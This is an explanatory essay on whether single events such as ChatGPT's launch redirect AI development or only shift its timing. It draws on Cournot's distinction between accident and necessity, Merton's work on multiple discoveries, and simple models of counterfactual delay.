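# Do single events redirect AI development or only change its timing?

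## What is the difference between redirecting AI and changing its dates?

Histories of AI tend to focus on particular events, such as a product launch, a ban on selling chips or a fatal accident. Such an event may redirect development, sending it somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, or it may only change the timing, bringing forward or delaying something that was coming anyway. The two are easy to confuse because they look the same in the first weeks after the event.

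The best-known case is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT holds typed conversations using a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Many observers saw the launch as a turning point. The chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia called it AI's "iPhone moment", according to Semafor's *Two years ago ChatGPT triggered an AI boom*, and the economics site EconoFact says the use of AI exploded from November 2022, after years of slow progress.

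The opposite reading is that ChatGPT only changed when the public noticed what language models could do. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in June 2020, and most of the public had not noticed how good it was. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method later used in ChatGPT. In RLHF, a system produces outputs, receives scores based on people's judgements of them, and shifts towards whatever scores well. Critics had said that this work hastened dangerous AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT made its impression because people's idea of language models had fallen far behind the reality, and that this gap would have closed anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT.

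In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, or 2 to 5 per cent of a 2023 total that the commenter guessed at $200 to $500 billion. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that without the launch, artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) would arrive one to four weeks later. The commenter thought eight to sixteen weeks. Even the higher guess is a delay of less than four months, though both are rough and Christiano said he had not thought much about his.

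The commenter also worried that AI might be harder to regulate now that Microsoft and Google were racing each other and had both committed themselves to it. Another participant expected the reverse, since large firms often favour rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. So two people could nearly agree about how far ChatGPT had moved the date of AGI and still not agree on whether it had changed the kind of industry that would build AGI or the laws that industry would work under.

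### Events, forces and counterfactuals

From here on, an *event* means something that can be dated to days or months, such as a release, an accident, a scandal, or a legal change. A *structural force* is a lasting condition, such as cheaper computing or military competition, that pushes development in one direction regardless of who is in charge. The nineteenth-century French thinker Antoine-Augustin Cournot drew a related distinction between accident and necessity. An event can create a structural force. For example, a law passed in an afternoon may influence developers for decades.

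Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, connects redirection and timing with different ways of studying social change. One is to look for general trends, and the other is to examine unique circumstances, including a single catastrophe that permanently alters a society's course. He considers the approaches complementary, and complains that recent scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe extrapolate trends but leave out the conflicts and reversals of actual history. In his view, these scenarios remain close to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops in a largely fixed order that human choices can do little to change.

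An event's effect is the difference between what happened and a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the event. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, and it is ambiguous until we specify exactly what to remove. If we remove only the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and suppose that OpenAI waited for GPT-4, the result is a delay of a few months. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, removes much more. In its imagined history, nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, never talks to the future heads of the leading laboratories. Offices discover language models in 2025, without years of hype or any discussion of catastrophic risk. The essay is fiction and proves nothing about ChatGPT, but it illustrates that removing certain people is a much bigger change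 than removing a certain launch, and that the technology may appear in both cases.

Changed forecasts are weak evidence of a changed future. A contributor to *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?* reported that the date they expected for AGI had hardly moved, while the date for narrower AI, still powerful enough to upset schools and many industries, had come closer. That tells us what one person learned from the launch. A product can show people that a technology is further along than they had thought and leave the date of the next advance where it was. (It can also do both, if the surprise brings in money.)

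Many events can matter to AI investment at once. Christiano at first objected that if ChatGPT deserved credit for $10 billion, then so did GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI, decisions at Google and many other things, and the total would far exceed the variation there was to explain. He later corrected the arithmetic. When causes are independent, their swings partly cancel, so the squares of the swings add up rather than the swings themselves. If investment typically strays from its expected level by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each be responsible for a swing of $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

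*Timing* is when AI reaches a given outcome, and *direction* is which outcome it reaches: the kind of system, who controls it, and how people make and use it. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes the contrast as "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there".

### Four effects an event can have

Let *x*(*t*) be the state AI would have been in at time *t* after the event if the event had not happened, and let *y*(*t*) be its actual state then.

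A shift in date means that *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t* + *d*). Every subsequent stage comes earlier by the same interval *d*, or later if *d* is negative. A lasting change of speed means that *y*(*t*) = *x*(*kt*), where *k* is the new speed as a multiple of the old. If *k* is 1.1, ten years of progress take about nine years and one month, a lead of eleven months. Twenty years of progress take about eighteen years and two months, which doubles the lead. In both cases AI passes through the same stages in the same order.

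In a detour followed by a return, AI leaves the path it would have taken without the event and later rejoins it, perhaps with some delay. For example, an accident might lead firms to drop a method and take it up again ten years later. The end state is different if AI settles somewhere it would never have reached without the event. A temporary lead that becomes one company's permanent control of the technology would count, provided that control would otherwise have stayed divided.

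This division draws partly on Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, which represents humanity's future as a curve. The horizontal axis is time, the height is the value of the world at each moment, and the area underneath is the value of the whole future. Present actions might let humanity reach each point a year sooner, speed up progress temporarily or permanently, or tip society from one long-term equilibrium into another. Ord names the idealised changes advancements, speed-ups, gains and enhancements. Advancements correspond to the shift in date and speed-ups to the lasting change of speed, while gains and enhancements raise the height of the curve.

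The curve is too simple for this question because two futures of equal value would look the same on it, even if they had different machines with different owners. Ord also mentions an alternative that suits direction better, in which a civilisation is a point moving through a space of many dimensions. He notes that anyone who uses it must choose whether the same path at another speed counts as a different trajectory; in this report it counts as a change of timing.

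A pure shift in date is probably rarer than it sounds. In Ord's thought experiment, all kinds of progress advance together by a year. An AI release advances AI but leaves elections, courts, treaties and school timetables roughly where they were, so AI that comes a year early may arrive under a different government and with less developed law. Ord treats advancing some kinds of progress relative to others as a way of changing the destination. A shift of a few weeks will seldom matter in this way, though it might if a decisive vote fell within those weeks.

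### How finely to describe the outcome

Whether an event redirected AI or only changed its dates also depends on the *level of detail*, which is how finely one describes the outcome. Descriptions range from "capable AI exists" to "one firm sells this kind of model". A broad outcome such as "machines do most office work" can be reached in many ways, so it may still happen at nearly the same date after an event that ruins a leading company or discredits a method. The same event may determine which firms own the machines, how the machines work, and what safeguards they have. In that case the event is important, even though it didn't change whether machines would do office work.

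Several technical choices lie between the broad description and the narrow one. In symbolic AI, programmers write facts and rules as explicit symbols, and the machine draws conclusions from them. A neural network is a web of simple numerical units with no such rules, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs improve. Neural networks need enormous numbers of similar calculations, and a graphics chip, a processor first designed for drawing images, can do many of them at once. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Most current language models are transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer relates each word in a passage to the others and can process the words of a training text in parallel.

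Other differences concern who controls AI. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. An open-weight developer publishes its models' weights, the connection strengths that training produced, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the models. Capable AI can exist whether there are two frontier developers or twenty, and whether or not they publish their weights.

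Forecasters are usually more confident about broad outcomes than about details. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this pattern in the writing of Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who forecast in 1983 that accelerating technology would transform human life beyond recognition. Vinge was more confident about the outcome than about the technical process behind it, which he thought unpredictable and unimportant. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later accepted that any single technology grows fast and then levels off, but argued that a succession of technologies keeps overall progress exponential. In his view, the failure of one technology has little effect on overall progress because another takes its place.

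Coarse forecasts can still be wrong. Fisher and Severini also recall the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and concluded in the 1900s that technological progress would become a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. Broad outcomes also look inevitable partly just because so many different worlds fit the description. In *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem treats necessity and contingency as degrees of stability that depend on how one describes what happened. An outcome is more contingent the more it depends on small differences in the starting conditions. We therefore have to specify the outcome before we can judge whether it was contingent or necessary.

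Any claim that an event redirected AI or only changed its timing must also specify the period being compared. In December 2022, a world without ChatGPT would have differed a good deal from the actual one. If a substitute would have come by the following spring, the difference in access to a capable chatbot would have largely disappeared by summer, but a difference in who had entered the AI race might only have begun to show.

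### Three tests

One test is whether another event would soon have had the same effect. For ChatGPT, the obvious candidate is GPT-4. But a substitute has to be independent of the event it replaces. Christiano's critic pointed out that the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI, and argued that its system was therefore not evidence that others would have built one unprompted.

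MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to quantify replacement. To calculate the change in value due to an event, they multiply three terms: significance, the value that a state of affairs adds per unit of time; persistence, how long it lasts; and contingency, the share of that duration attributable to the event. Suppose that people use chat assistants for fifty years after ChatGPT, and that without it they would have started one year later and stopped at the same date. The contingency is 2 per cent, because only one of the fifty years is attributable to ChatGPT. A safety rule that lasts only ten years but would never otherwise have existed has a contingency of 100 per cent.

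If only one method can do the job, the absence of an event may delay the result but can hardly redirect it, so it matters whether rival methods were workable. Christiano believed that OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT on good written dialogues, without RLHF, to very similar effect. His critic doubted this and later cited the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released in Bing in early 2023, which one participant guessed had not gone through RLHF. Another participant blamed poor training, since older models without RLHF lacked some of the chatbot's faults. This one product cannot settle the question, because the participants were guessing about how it was trained. Rival methods are best judged as they stood at the date of the event, because a method that looks hopeless ten years later may have declined because the event drew money and staff away from it.

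An event's effect on timing may shrink or grow over time. Christiano expected some delays to undo themselves. He argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been slower at first, but would have sped up abruptly once people saw their mistake. His critic feared that ChatGPT's effect would grow instead, because the first extra investment would attract more.

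Together, the answers suggest which of the four effects the event had. A quick substitute and a constant gap in dates indicate that it shifted the date. If the stages are the same but the gap keeps widening, it changed the speed. When rival paths were open and AI took a different one, a difference that fades means the event caused a detour. If that difference instead persists or grows, AI may end up in a different place.

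## What did Cournot mean by accident and necessity?

Antoine-Augustin Cournot (1801–1877), a French mathematician remembered for bringing mathematics into economics, asked whether events throughout modern history had changed its course or only hastened what was coming. People now ask the same question about ChatGPT. In *Considérations sur la marche des idées et des événements* (1872), he tried to separate the accidental causes of events from the lasting ones. He thought this required asking how things would probably have gone if a particular accident had not happened. In his view, historians were right to avoid such questions, since their job is to give a true account of what did happen. He regarded his own work as a kind of philosophy, which has to make do with probabilities.

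When Cournot began to write, the standard view was that of the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace, who held that "chance" is only a name for our ignorance of causes. Thierry Martin's *Hasard et Histoire* quotes the 1814 passage in which Laplace imagines an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. If it could also do the calculations, nothing in the past or the future would be uncertain to it.

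Cournot thought that chance was real even though everything has causes. For him, a chance event results from the meeting of two or more series of causes that do not depend on one another. Broad (1913), reviewing *Essai sur les Fondements de nos Connaissances*, describes such an event as consisting of "contemporary terms in two or more independent causal series". For example, a roof tile loosened by years of frost might fall on a man walking to the baker's. One series of causes fully explains why the tile fell, and another fully explains why the man was there, but neither explains why the two met at that second. Gail Kennedy, in a 1957 review reproduced in MacTutor's *An essay on the foundations of our knowledge*, calls such an event a fact without a law, though not one without a cause, since it needs several causes.

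### Two comets

Cournot's definition separates chance from unpredictability. If the sun and the earth slowly lost their heat until the earth could no longer support life, that end would follow from the normal working of the solar system. If a comet from far outside the solar system struck the earth and killed everything on it, that would be an accident, and Cournot insisted that it would remain one even if astronomers could calculate the date in advance. He said the same of a mountain lake that bursts its banks. Better science might make the flood predictable, and dams or new forests might protect people from it, but it would still be accidental. By this definition, a scandal at an AI company can be an accident even if many of its staff expected it, and a lasting trend can be necessary even if nobody forecast it.

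Cournot discusses another comet in a book of 1861, in a passage that Martin quotes at length. Astronomers can use the laws of planetary motion to work out the planets' past positions from their present ones. But if a comet once passed through the solar system, disturbed the planets, and then broke up or left for good, these calculations would be wrong for dates before its visit. For example, if the comet changed one planet's average motion by a hundredth of a degree a year, the calculated position would be right for every date since the visit but ten degrees out for a date a thousand years before it. Astronomers could discover the mistake only from an old record, not from the laws or the planets' present positions.

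Laplace's imaginary intelligence would not be fooled, because it would know where the comet or its fragments are now and could trace them back. The example therefore doesn't refute Laplace on what is predictable in principle. But it shows that a theory of one system leaves out whatever reaches that system from outside, and that even a perfect calculator would have to explain the comet and the planets separately. The same limit applies to trends in technology. Even with an exact measure of the falling cost of computing, no one could work out from that curve alone when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, much less what would have happened without the launch.

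Cournot noticed that the past can also become unrecoverable without outside interference. In an example from 1875, someone heats a metal globe unevenly and leaves it to cool. Once the globe has reached the temperature of its surroundings, no measurement can show which side was hotter. He concluded, a little provocatively, that reason gives us better scientific knowledge of the future than of the past.

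### Annals, tables and histories

Cournot used games and astronomical tables to explain what he meant by history. In trente-et-quarante, a card game of pure chance, no deal affects the next, so a record of play gives statistics but no story. Astronomical tables have no story either, because each position of the planets completely determines those that follow. A chess match does have a story, with critical moments and a resolution, because each move affects later ones without completely determining them.

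Applying this to science, Cournot wrote that if discoveries could come in any order, the sciences would have only *annals*, like the registers in which medieval monks recorded floods, comets and monstrous births. If each discovery necessarily led to the next in a fixed logical order, the sciences would have only a *chronological table*, and chance could only lengthen or shorten the intervals between discoveries. A *history* needs both general tendencies, which prevail in the long run because they come from the permanent nature of things, and accidents that decide the details.

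The chronological table is the claim that events change only timing. With *x*(*t*) and *y*(*t*) as before, now for the state of a science without and with the event, this means that

*y*(*t*) = *x*(*g*(*t*)),

where *g* can be any function that never decreases. The shift in date and the lasting change of speed are the simplest cases, but *g* may also be irregular, so that a science stalls for thirty years and then rushes ahead. What the formula rules out is a stage that would not otherwise have occurred, and so it rules out both detours and new destinations. It puts no limit on the length of a delay.

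Cournot rejected both the annals and the chronological table as extremes, but he thought science moves closer to the table as research becomes better organised, researchers become more numerous, and they communicate more easily. Eventually the sciences might leave what he called their historical phase. By these criteria, AI research should be very close to a table, since it has thousands of researchers who publish rapidly. This is perhaps the best general reason to expect a single release to change little except the timing of later developments.

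Cournot limited the argument to sciences whose subject matter exists independently of the human mind. In those sciences, he said, nothing that comes from an inventor's personal tastes or from the order of discovery can last indefinitely, because people must eventually notice the better answer. But in politics, languages, religions, the arts and civil institutions, an accident can leave permanent traces or even govern everything that follows, as an early move can in chess. He compared such accidents to the number of Jupiter's moons, which probably has no deeper reason but may last as long as the world.

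Cournot says less about machines. He remarks in passing that civilisation has a common stock which always advances "in the manner of the sciences or of industry", so he apparently thought that the effects of accidents fade in industry as they do in science. That is doubtful as a general rule, because a company with factories, customers and trained staff may have good reasons to keep using a method it knows is worse. AI also falls on both sides of his distinction. What a neural network can learn from a given body of text does not depend on anyone's opinion, but the network's ownership and the laws that cover it are institutions of the kind in which he expected the effects of accidents to last.

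### One voyage, several verdicts

Cournot's chapter on the European settlement of America best shows how he uses the distinction. He begins with a story from the explorer and naturalist Alexander von Humboldt. As Columbus sailed west in 1492, one of his captains, Martín Alonso Pinzón, saw parrots flying south-west and persuaded him to change course. Humboldt thought that on the old course the Gulf Stream would have carried the ships to Florida and perhaps on to Virginia, and that the later United States might then have had a Spanish and Catholic population. Cournot sets this example aside and turns to "less microscopic" accidents.

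Cournot called it pure accident that Spain accepted Columbus's proposal after other governments had refused it, but he warned against exaggerating its importance. The time of the great voyages had come. The Portuguese did not need Columbus to find the sea route to India, and within forty years of their finding it, some mishap at sea would have brought a ship to Brazil. From there or another landing, Europeans would soon have explored the rest of the continent. So as far as the discovery itself is concerned, Columbus affected only the date.

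Cournot thought the most important accident was that the age of discovery coincided with a period of extraordinary religious and military fervour in Spain. The discoveries strengthened that fervour but did not create it. Without the coincidence, what we call Latin America would not exist. French and English adventurers would have reached Mexico and Peru some decades later and, instead of destroying the empires there by force as the Spanish did, would have traded with them, corrupted them and slowly taken them over.

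For the economy of western Europe as a whole, though, Cournot again ruled out chance. Europeans would have found American gold and silver "a little earlier, a little later", and the metal would have transformed their trade whichever country mined it. So one voyage changed only the timing of the discovery and of its economic effects in Europe, but it changed the direction of the language, religion and government of half a continent. Cournot gave a different verdict for each outcome, though he did not speak of levels of detail.

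Cournot's evidence is uneven. His claim about Brazil has good support, since a Portuguese fleet bound for India under Pedro Álvares Cabral did land there in 1500, only eight years after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic. It isn't a perfect test, because the Portuguese already knew there was land to the west. His account of a French and English conquest is much more speculative. He relies on nineteenth-century ideas about national character and assumes that the native rulers' descendants would have disappeared under European immigration in any case.

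### A little earlier, or two thousand years

Cournot used the same phrase about the rise of mechanics, the mathematical study of motion, in the seventeenth century. Martin, in *Des dangers de l'humour en histoire des sciences* (2007), quotes him saying that general causes could not fail to bring about the triumph of the idea, a little earlier or a little later. As with the chronological table, only the date was open. In Cournot's account, Galileo and his contemporaries determined when mechanics rose, but it would have risen anyway.

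Yet Cournot also remarked that the mathematical theory of chance arose when it did largely by chance, and that people could have built it in antiquity. He was probably thinking of how little mathematics the founders needed. One of their first problems was how to divide the stakes when a game breaks off early. Suppose two players put in 32 coins each, the first to win three rounds takes all 64, and they have to stop when Anne has won two rounds and Ben one. If they played one more round, Anne would either win and take 64 or be level with Ben, in which case each would be due 32. So Anne is certain of 32 coins and has an even chance of the other 32, which makes her fair share 48 and Ben's 16. Blaise Pascal solved problems like this in the 1650s, and an ancient Greek mathematician could have followed every step.

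In 1970 Ernest Coumet took Cournot's quip as the title and starting point of a study of Pascal's solution, which he explained as part of a deep change in seventeenth-century thought. Martin concludes that Cournot had looked only at technical conditions and forgotten the cultural ones. The quip contradicted Cournot's own historical account. The Greeks had the techniques, but by that account they valued geometry for its rigour and beauty much more than for its uses, while people in the seventeenth century wanted to use mathematics to master the real world. Cournot had described the theory of combinations, on which the study of probability draws, as another way mathematics entered the world in that century.

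Martin is convincing about the contradiction. It is harder to establish that ancient culture ruled out a theory of probability, because the theory would be missing from antiquity whether it was impossible or the Greeks were merely unlucky. Its long absence is some evidence of a lasting obstacle. If each generation had independently had a one-in-ten chance of finding the theory, the probability that thirty generations in a row would miss it would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. However, the figure of one in ten is invented, and the generations were not really independent.

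Both of Cournot's remarks concern timing, but on very different scales. If he was right, accident moved the arrival of mechanics by some years or decades, but delayed the theory of probability by roughly two thousand years, during which an entire civilisation rose and fell. Saying that an event affected "only" the timing of a technology therefore tells us little until we know how long the delay was and what else changed in the meantime. Martin's explanation also implies that a rival method was available only if people were able to carry it out and had some reason to try.

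### Degrees of independence

Cournot's definition requires that the series of causes be independent, and complete independence is hard to find. He allowed that all series might share a single first cause, such as a divine decree, and still count as independent later on. Martin points out that treating the series as separate is only a convenient simplification. In Cournot's considered view, events form a network whose parts are all connected, though not all in the same way or to the same degree.

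Probability theory has a way to express this. Two kinds of event, A and B, are independent if

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

If AI companies make hurried launches in one month out of ten and suffer embarrassing failures in one month out of ten, then independent launches and failures should fall in the same month about once in a hundred months. If they coincide five times as often, something probably connects them. A failure connected to a hurried launch is not much of an accident in Cournot's sense. Competition pushed the company to launch early, and would probably have produced another failure if that one had not occurred. Neural networks and graphics chips had separate origins, so their meeting comes closer to what he meant by an accident.

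Historians can seldom count coincidences this way, because they have one history and not hundreds of months of similar cases. Cournot knew this and relied on what he called philosophical probability, a judgement that one explanation brings more order to the facts than another. Broad notes that such judgements come in degrees but cannot be measured accurately, and that Cournot thought they could still justify complete conviction.

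### The problem of hindsight

A more serious difficulty with the lasting causes is that someone has to decide which facts are dominant. Cournot says, in a passage translated in *The Twilight of History* (1972), that the philosophy of history selects from all events the "general dominant facts" that make up its skeleton. He compared lasting causes to the uneven weight of a loaded die. The hand throws it differently every time, but over many throws the ace comes up too often because of the die's shape. He added that a weak king such as Louis XV may lean whichever way his mistress or favourite pushes him, although his dynasty is already condemned.

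The comparison is flawed because we can throw a die a thousand times but can't rerun the French Revolution. A single throw that shows an ace is very poor evidence that the die is loaded. Had the French monarchy survived the Revolution, a historian could have found deep causes for that too, such as the loyalty of the peasants or the wealth of the country. Similarly, it's easy to list the forces that favoured neural networks now that they have succeeded, and anyone who does so should ask whether the list would have convinced a sceptic beforehand.

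Cournot dated the preface of the *Considérations* January 1868. When he returned to the manuscript after the war with Prussia and the Paris Commune, he expected to find it badly out of date, but found that it needed some cuts and no notable changes. He may have correctly identified causes that no war could disturb, or his scheme may have been flexible enough to accommodate anything. He also forecast that civilised nations would one day have "gazettes rather than histories", because great figures and passions would count for less. That forecast looks rather poor after the twentieth century, though he made it conditional on nothing stopping the general advance of civilisation.

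The choice of dominant facts also depends on scale. In another passage from *The Twilight of History*, Cournot turns from world history to that of the West and says that facts which had just looked like details have now become facts of the first order. *La philosophie de l'histoire de Cournot* stresses that he recognised distinct levels of determination in historical causes, meaning that a cause can be dominant for one question and negligible for another.

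### Necessity as insensitivity

Part of the difficulty disappears if we judge contingency, as the previous section did, by how sensitive an outcome is to the starting conditions. Ben-Menahem (1997) proposed this measure in *Historical contingency*. On this measure, the less an outcome depends on the starting conditions, the more necessary it is. The final temperature of Cournot's cooling globe is necessary in this sense. Wherever the heat starts, the globe ends at the temperature of the room, and the starting arrangement affects only how long the cooling takes. The path of rain falling on a mountain ridge is contingent, because a difference of a few centimetres can determine which side a drop runs down, and perhaps which sea it reaches.

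The drop and the globe obey physical laws equally strictly. Under Ben-Menahem's definition, then, an event can have a cause without being necessary. The definition also separates contingency from chance, so we can ask whether the outcome would have survived a small change without first proving that two series of causes were independent. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, frames this as the question of whether all or most possible paths converged on the place where we ended up. Over ten years, a difference between two paths shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size if it halves every year, and grows to about a thousand times that size if it doubles every year.

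A French vote shows why the separation is useful. On 30 January 1875 the National Assembly adopted, by 353 votes to 352, an amendment that established the republic. Georges-Henri Bousquet, whose account Martin discusses, said that the amendment passed because an elderly royalist had left the chamber for "a very natural reason". With a margin of one vote, a very small change could have altered the result. Martin replies that the republic cannot have been due to chance, since the Assembly passed the amendment on second reading by 413 to 248. His argument is fair but not conclusive, because some members may have joined the winning side only after it had won. If so, the royalist's absence mattered more than we would infer from the later majority.

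Ben-Menahem's definition still requires us to decide which changes count as small. We also have to estimate what would have happened, and hindsight can still bias that estimate. The definition does allow for a tendency without assuming that history has a purpose.

### Tendency and fact in technology

The French ethnologist André Leroi-Gourhan (1911–1986) made a similar distinction for tools. In *L'Homme et la matière* (1943), he contrasted the technical *tendency* with the technical *fact*. According to a course sheet from the University of Technology of Compiègne, he wanted to explain why peoples who had never been in contact possessed nearly identical objects. He answered that they had the same bodily needs and worked under the same laws of matter, so they arrived at similar solutions that differed only in the details. Anyone who wants to store water needs a vessel that does not leak, which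 is the tendency, while the choice of a gourd, a skin or a painted pot is a fact about a particular people. Leroi-Gourhan also recognised degrees between the two, since one can describe a pot in more or less detail.

This clearly resembles Cournot's general tendencies and accidents of detail, but it is safest to call it a parallel rather than an influence. The introduction to an English anthology of Leroi-Gourhan's writings, *André Leroi-Gourhan on Technology* (2025), relates him to the sociologists Marcel Mauss and Émile Durkheim and the philosopher Henri Bergson, among others, but does not list Cournot. According to *Leroi-Gourhan and the Object of Technology* (2024), Leroi-Gourhan also regarded a people as a temporary convergence of traits, such as a language and a technology, that exist independently and later separate. This seems very similar to Cournot's meeting of independent series.

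Leroi-Gourhan's evidence for tendencies is better than Cournot's in one respect. Many peoples have faced the same practical problems, which gives us something like repeated throws of the die. But the throws have to be independent, so two similar tools are evidence of a tendency only if neither people copied the other. Leroi-Gourhan knew how easily copying could happen. Objects, or just the idea of them, sometimes passed from group to group across whole continents. He wrote that half of Japan's material life was Chinese in inspiration, although China had never conquered Japan. Rival AI laboratories share staff and ideas, so similar work at two of them is seldom independent.

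## Would someone else have made the same invention soon after?

The best evidence that a technology did not depend on its inventor is that someone else invented it independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, neither aware of the other, each worked out how to dissolve aluminium oxide in the molten mineral cryolite and extract the metal with an electric current. If Hall had chosen another career, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at nearly the same time.

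A *multiple discovery* occurs when two or more people independently make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 of them in a paper called "Are Inventions Inevitable?" Ogburn had wondered since his youth whether great men influence the course of change independently of social forces, according to the biographical page *William Fielding Ogburn*. The list suggested that great men mostly do not have this independent influence in science and technology.

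In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963) wrote that cases of people independently making the same discovery seem to show that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He added that people had repeatedly rediscovered this idea too, among them Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein.

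Merton had made a bolder claim in 1961, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes. He proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person made. On this view, the coincidence of Hall and Héroult is normal, and a *singleton*, a discovery that happened once, needs a special explanation. Often the explanation may just be that the other researchers heard of the first success before they had finished.

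A list of examples is weak support for such a general claim. Merton had about 260 cases by 1961, but an essay on the blog (Roughly) Daily points out that examples don't show how often multiples occur. For that we would also need to count the discoveries that nobody duplicated. Merton himself noted that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others worked on it and failed, so they cannot say how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely.

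The case of the English scientist Henry Cavendish comes closer to a test, because he left many of his discoveries unpublished and the rest of science had to proceed without them. Others later made the same discoveries, which supports Merton, but not always soon. Cavendish found in 1781 that electric current rises in proportion to voltage, and Georg Ohm published the same law forty-six years later, in 1827.

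### Five teams

Suppose that five teams are working on the same invention and that each has a constant success rate of 10 per cent a year. Together they have a rate of 50 per cent a year, so the average wait is 1/0.5 = 2 years. Without one of the teams it is 1/0.4 = 2.5 years. In general, *n* teams with a rate of *r* each take 1/(*nr*) years on average, and removing one of them adds

1/(*n*(*n* − 1)*r*) years.

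Removing one team delays the invention by five years if there were two teams, half a year if there were five, and about ten days if there were twenty. If there was only one team, the invention never comes.

Losing one of the five teams before anyone knows which will win delays the invention by half a year on average. Historians usually ask about losing the winner, which causes a longer delay. When the winner succeeds, the other four teams still face an average wait of 2.5 years, so without the winner the invention would have come 2.5 years later on average. The two figures are consistent because a team chosen beforehand has a one-in-five chance of being the winner, and a fifth of 2.5 years is half a year.

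The same arithmetic makes Merton's view of singletons more plausible. If the four losing teams hear of the success after a year and stop work, the chance that at least one of them has also succeeded within that year is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about 33 per cent. Two-thirds of such inventions would therefore be recorded as singletons, even though four other teams were working towards them.

Merton still thought geniuses mattered, because one genius does the work of many lesser scientists, whose separate discoveries would eventually add up to the same thing. If one of the five teams has a rate of 60 per cent a year instead of 10, the average wait is one year with that team and 2.5 years without it. Losing the genius would delay the invention considerably but not prevent it.

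All of this assumes that the teams are independent. If going without the missing team's published work halved the other four teams' rates, the wait would be five years rather than 2.5. If instead the missing team's staff joined the other teams and were just as productive, there would be no delay. Both cases are realistic because AI laboratories share ideas and staff.

The example also assumes that the teams are pursuing the same thing. Suppose two of them are building one design and three are building a rival design that does the same job. The pair's design has a 40 per cent chance of coming first, and removing one of the pair lowers that chance to 25 per cent. The average wait for a working machine of either design still grows only from 2 years to 2.5. But the rival design is now more likely to come first, and the difference may be permanent if the first machine later becomes too costly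 to replace.

Because the inevitability of a discovery depends on how many teams are working on it, Merton warned that if a funding body supports only one team per problem to avoid "wasteful duplication", the discovery may no longer be inevitable, at least for some time. Similarly, in AI, it's much easier to believe that others would soon have produced a capable chatbot than that they would have pursued an unpopular method that only one small group was working on.

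### How similar are the inventions?

Many inventions made independently by different people are the same only if described loosely. Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran a jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain independently ran his in April. Both had invented a jet engine, but von Ohain's first engine burned hydrogen and Whittle's burned liquid fuel, so they are different inventions under a narrower description.

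The date of an invention can also depend on how the invention is described. An article in the magazine Asterisk, about a project to chart the history of technology, gives the light-emitting diode as an example. A Soviet scientist, Oleg Losev, made a working one in 1927. In 1962 Texas Instruments reinvented it for infrared light and General Electric for visible red light, and in 1968 Hewlett-Packard produced the first practical displays. Someone arguing that inventions are inevitable could call this a triple discovery, but a sceptic could say that only General Electric invented the red diode, or that nobody repeated Losev's work for thirty-five years.

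This objection weakens the lists more than the principle. Hall and Héroult used the same process in the same year, so they still count as having made the same invention even when it is described strictly. But the objection does show that simultaneous inventions are evidence only about the features they share. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the US patent office for nearly identical telephones. Bell's were the fifth entry that day, Gray's were the thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent. The coincidence is good evidence that someone would have had a telephone in 1876 without Bell, but not that the same company would have owned it.

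### Is AI's future already written?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the most uncompromising recent case for inevitability in AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever people now choose. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the bottom. They conclude that AI that replaces workers entirely is certain to come, and that people can decide only whether to hasten it.

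The three founded Mechanize, a company that sells automation, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but not to think it false. Luke Drago answered it point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He also has a commercial interest, since his company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI meant to keep people economically useful.

The essay claims that inventions eventually arrive and makes the much stronger claim that they arrive in a fixed order. The second claim is close to Cournot's chronological table, in which only the intervals between discoveries can vary. A good objection to a fixed order may not be an objection to eventual arrival.

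The argument starts from the fact that technologies depend on earlier ones. Nobody could invent the telescope before people could grind lenses. Drago accepts this but denies that this dependence determines the order of everything else. For example, he sees no reason why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them.

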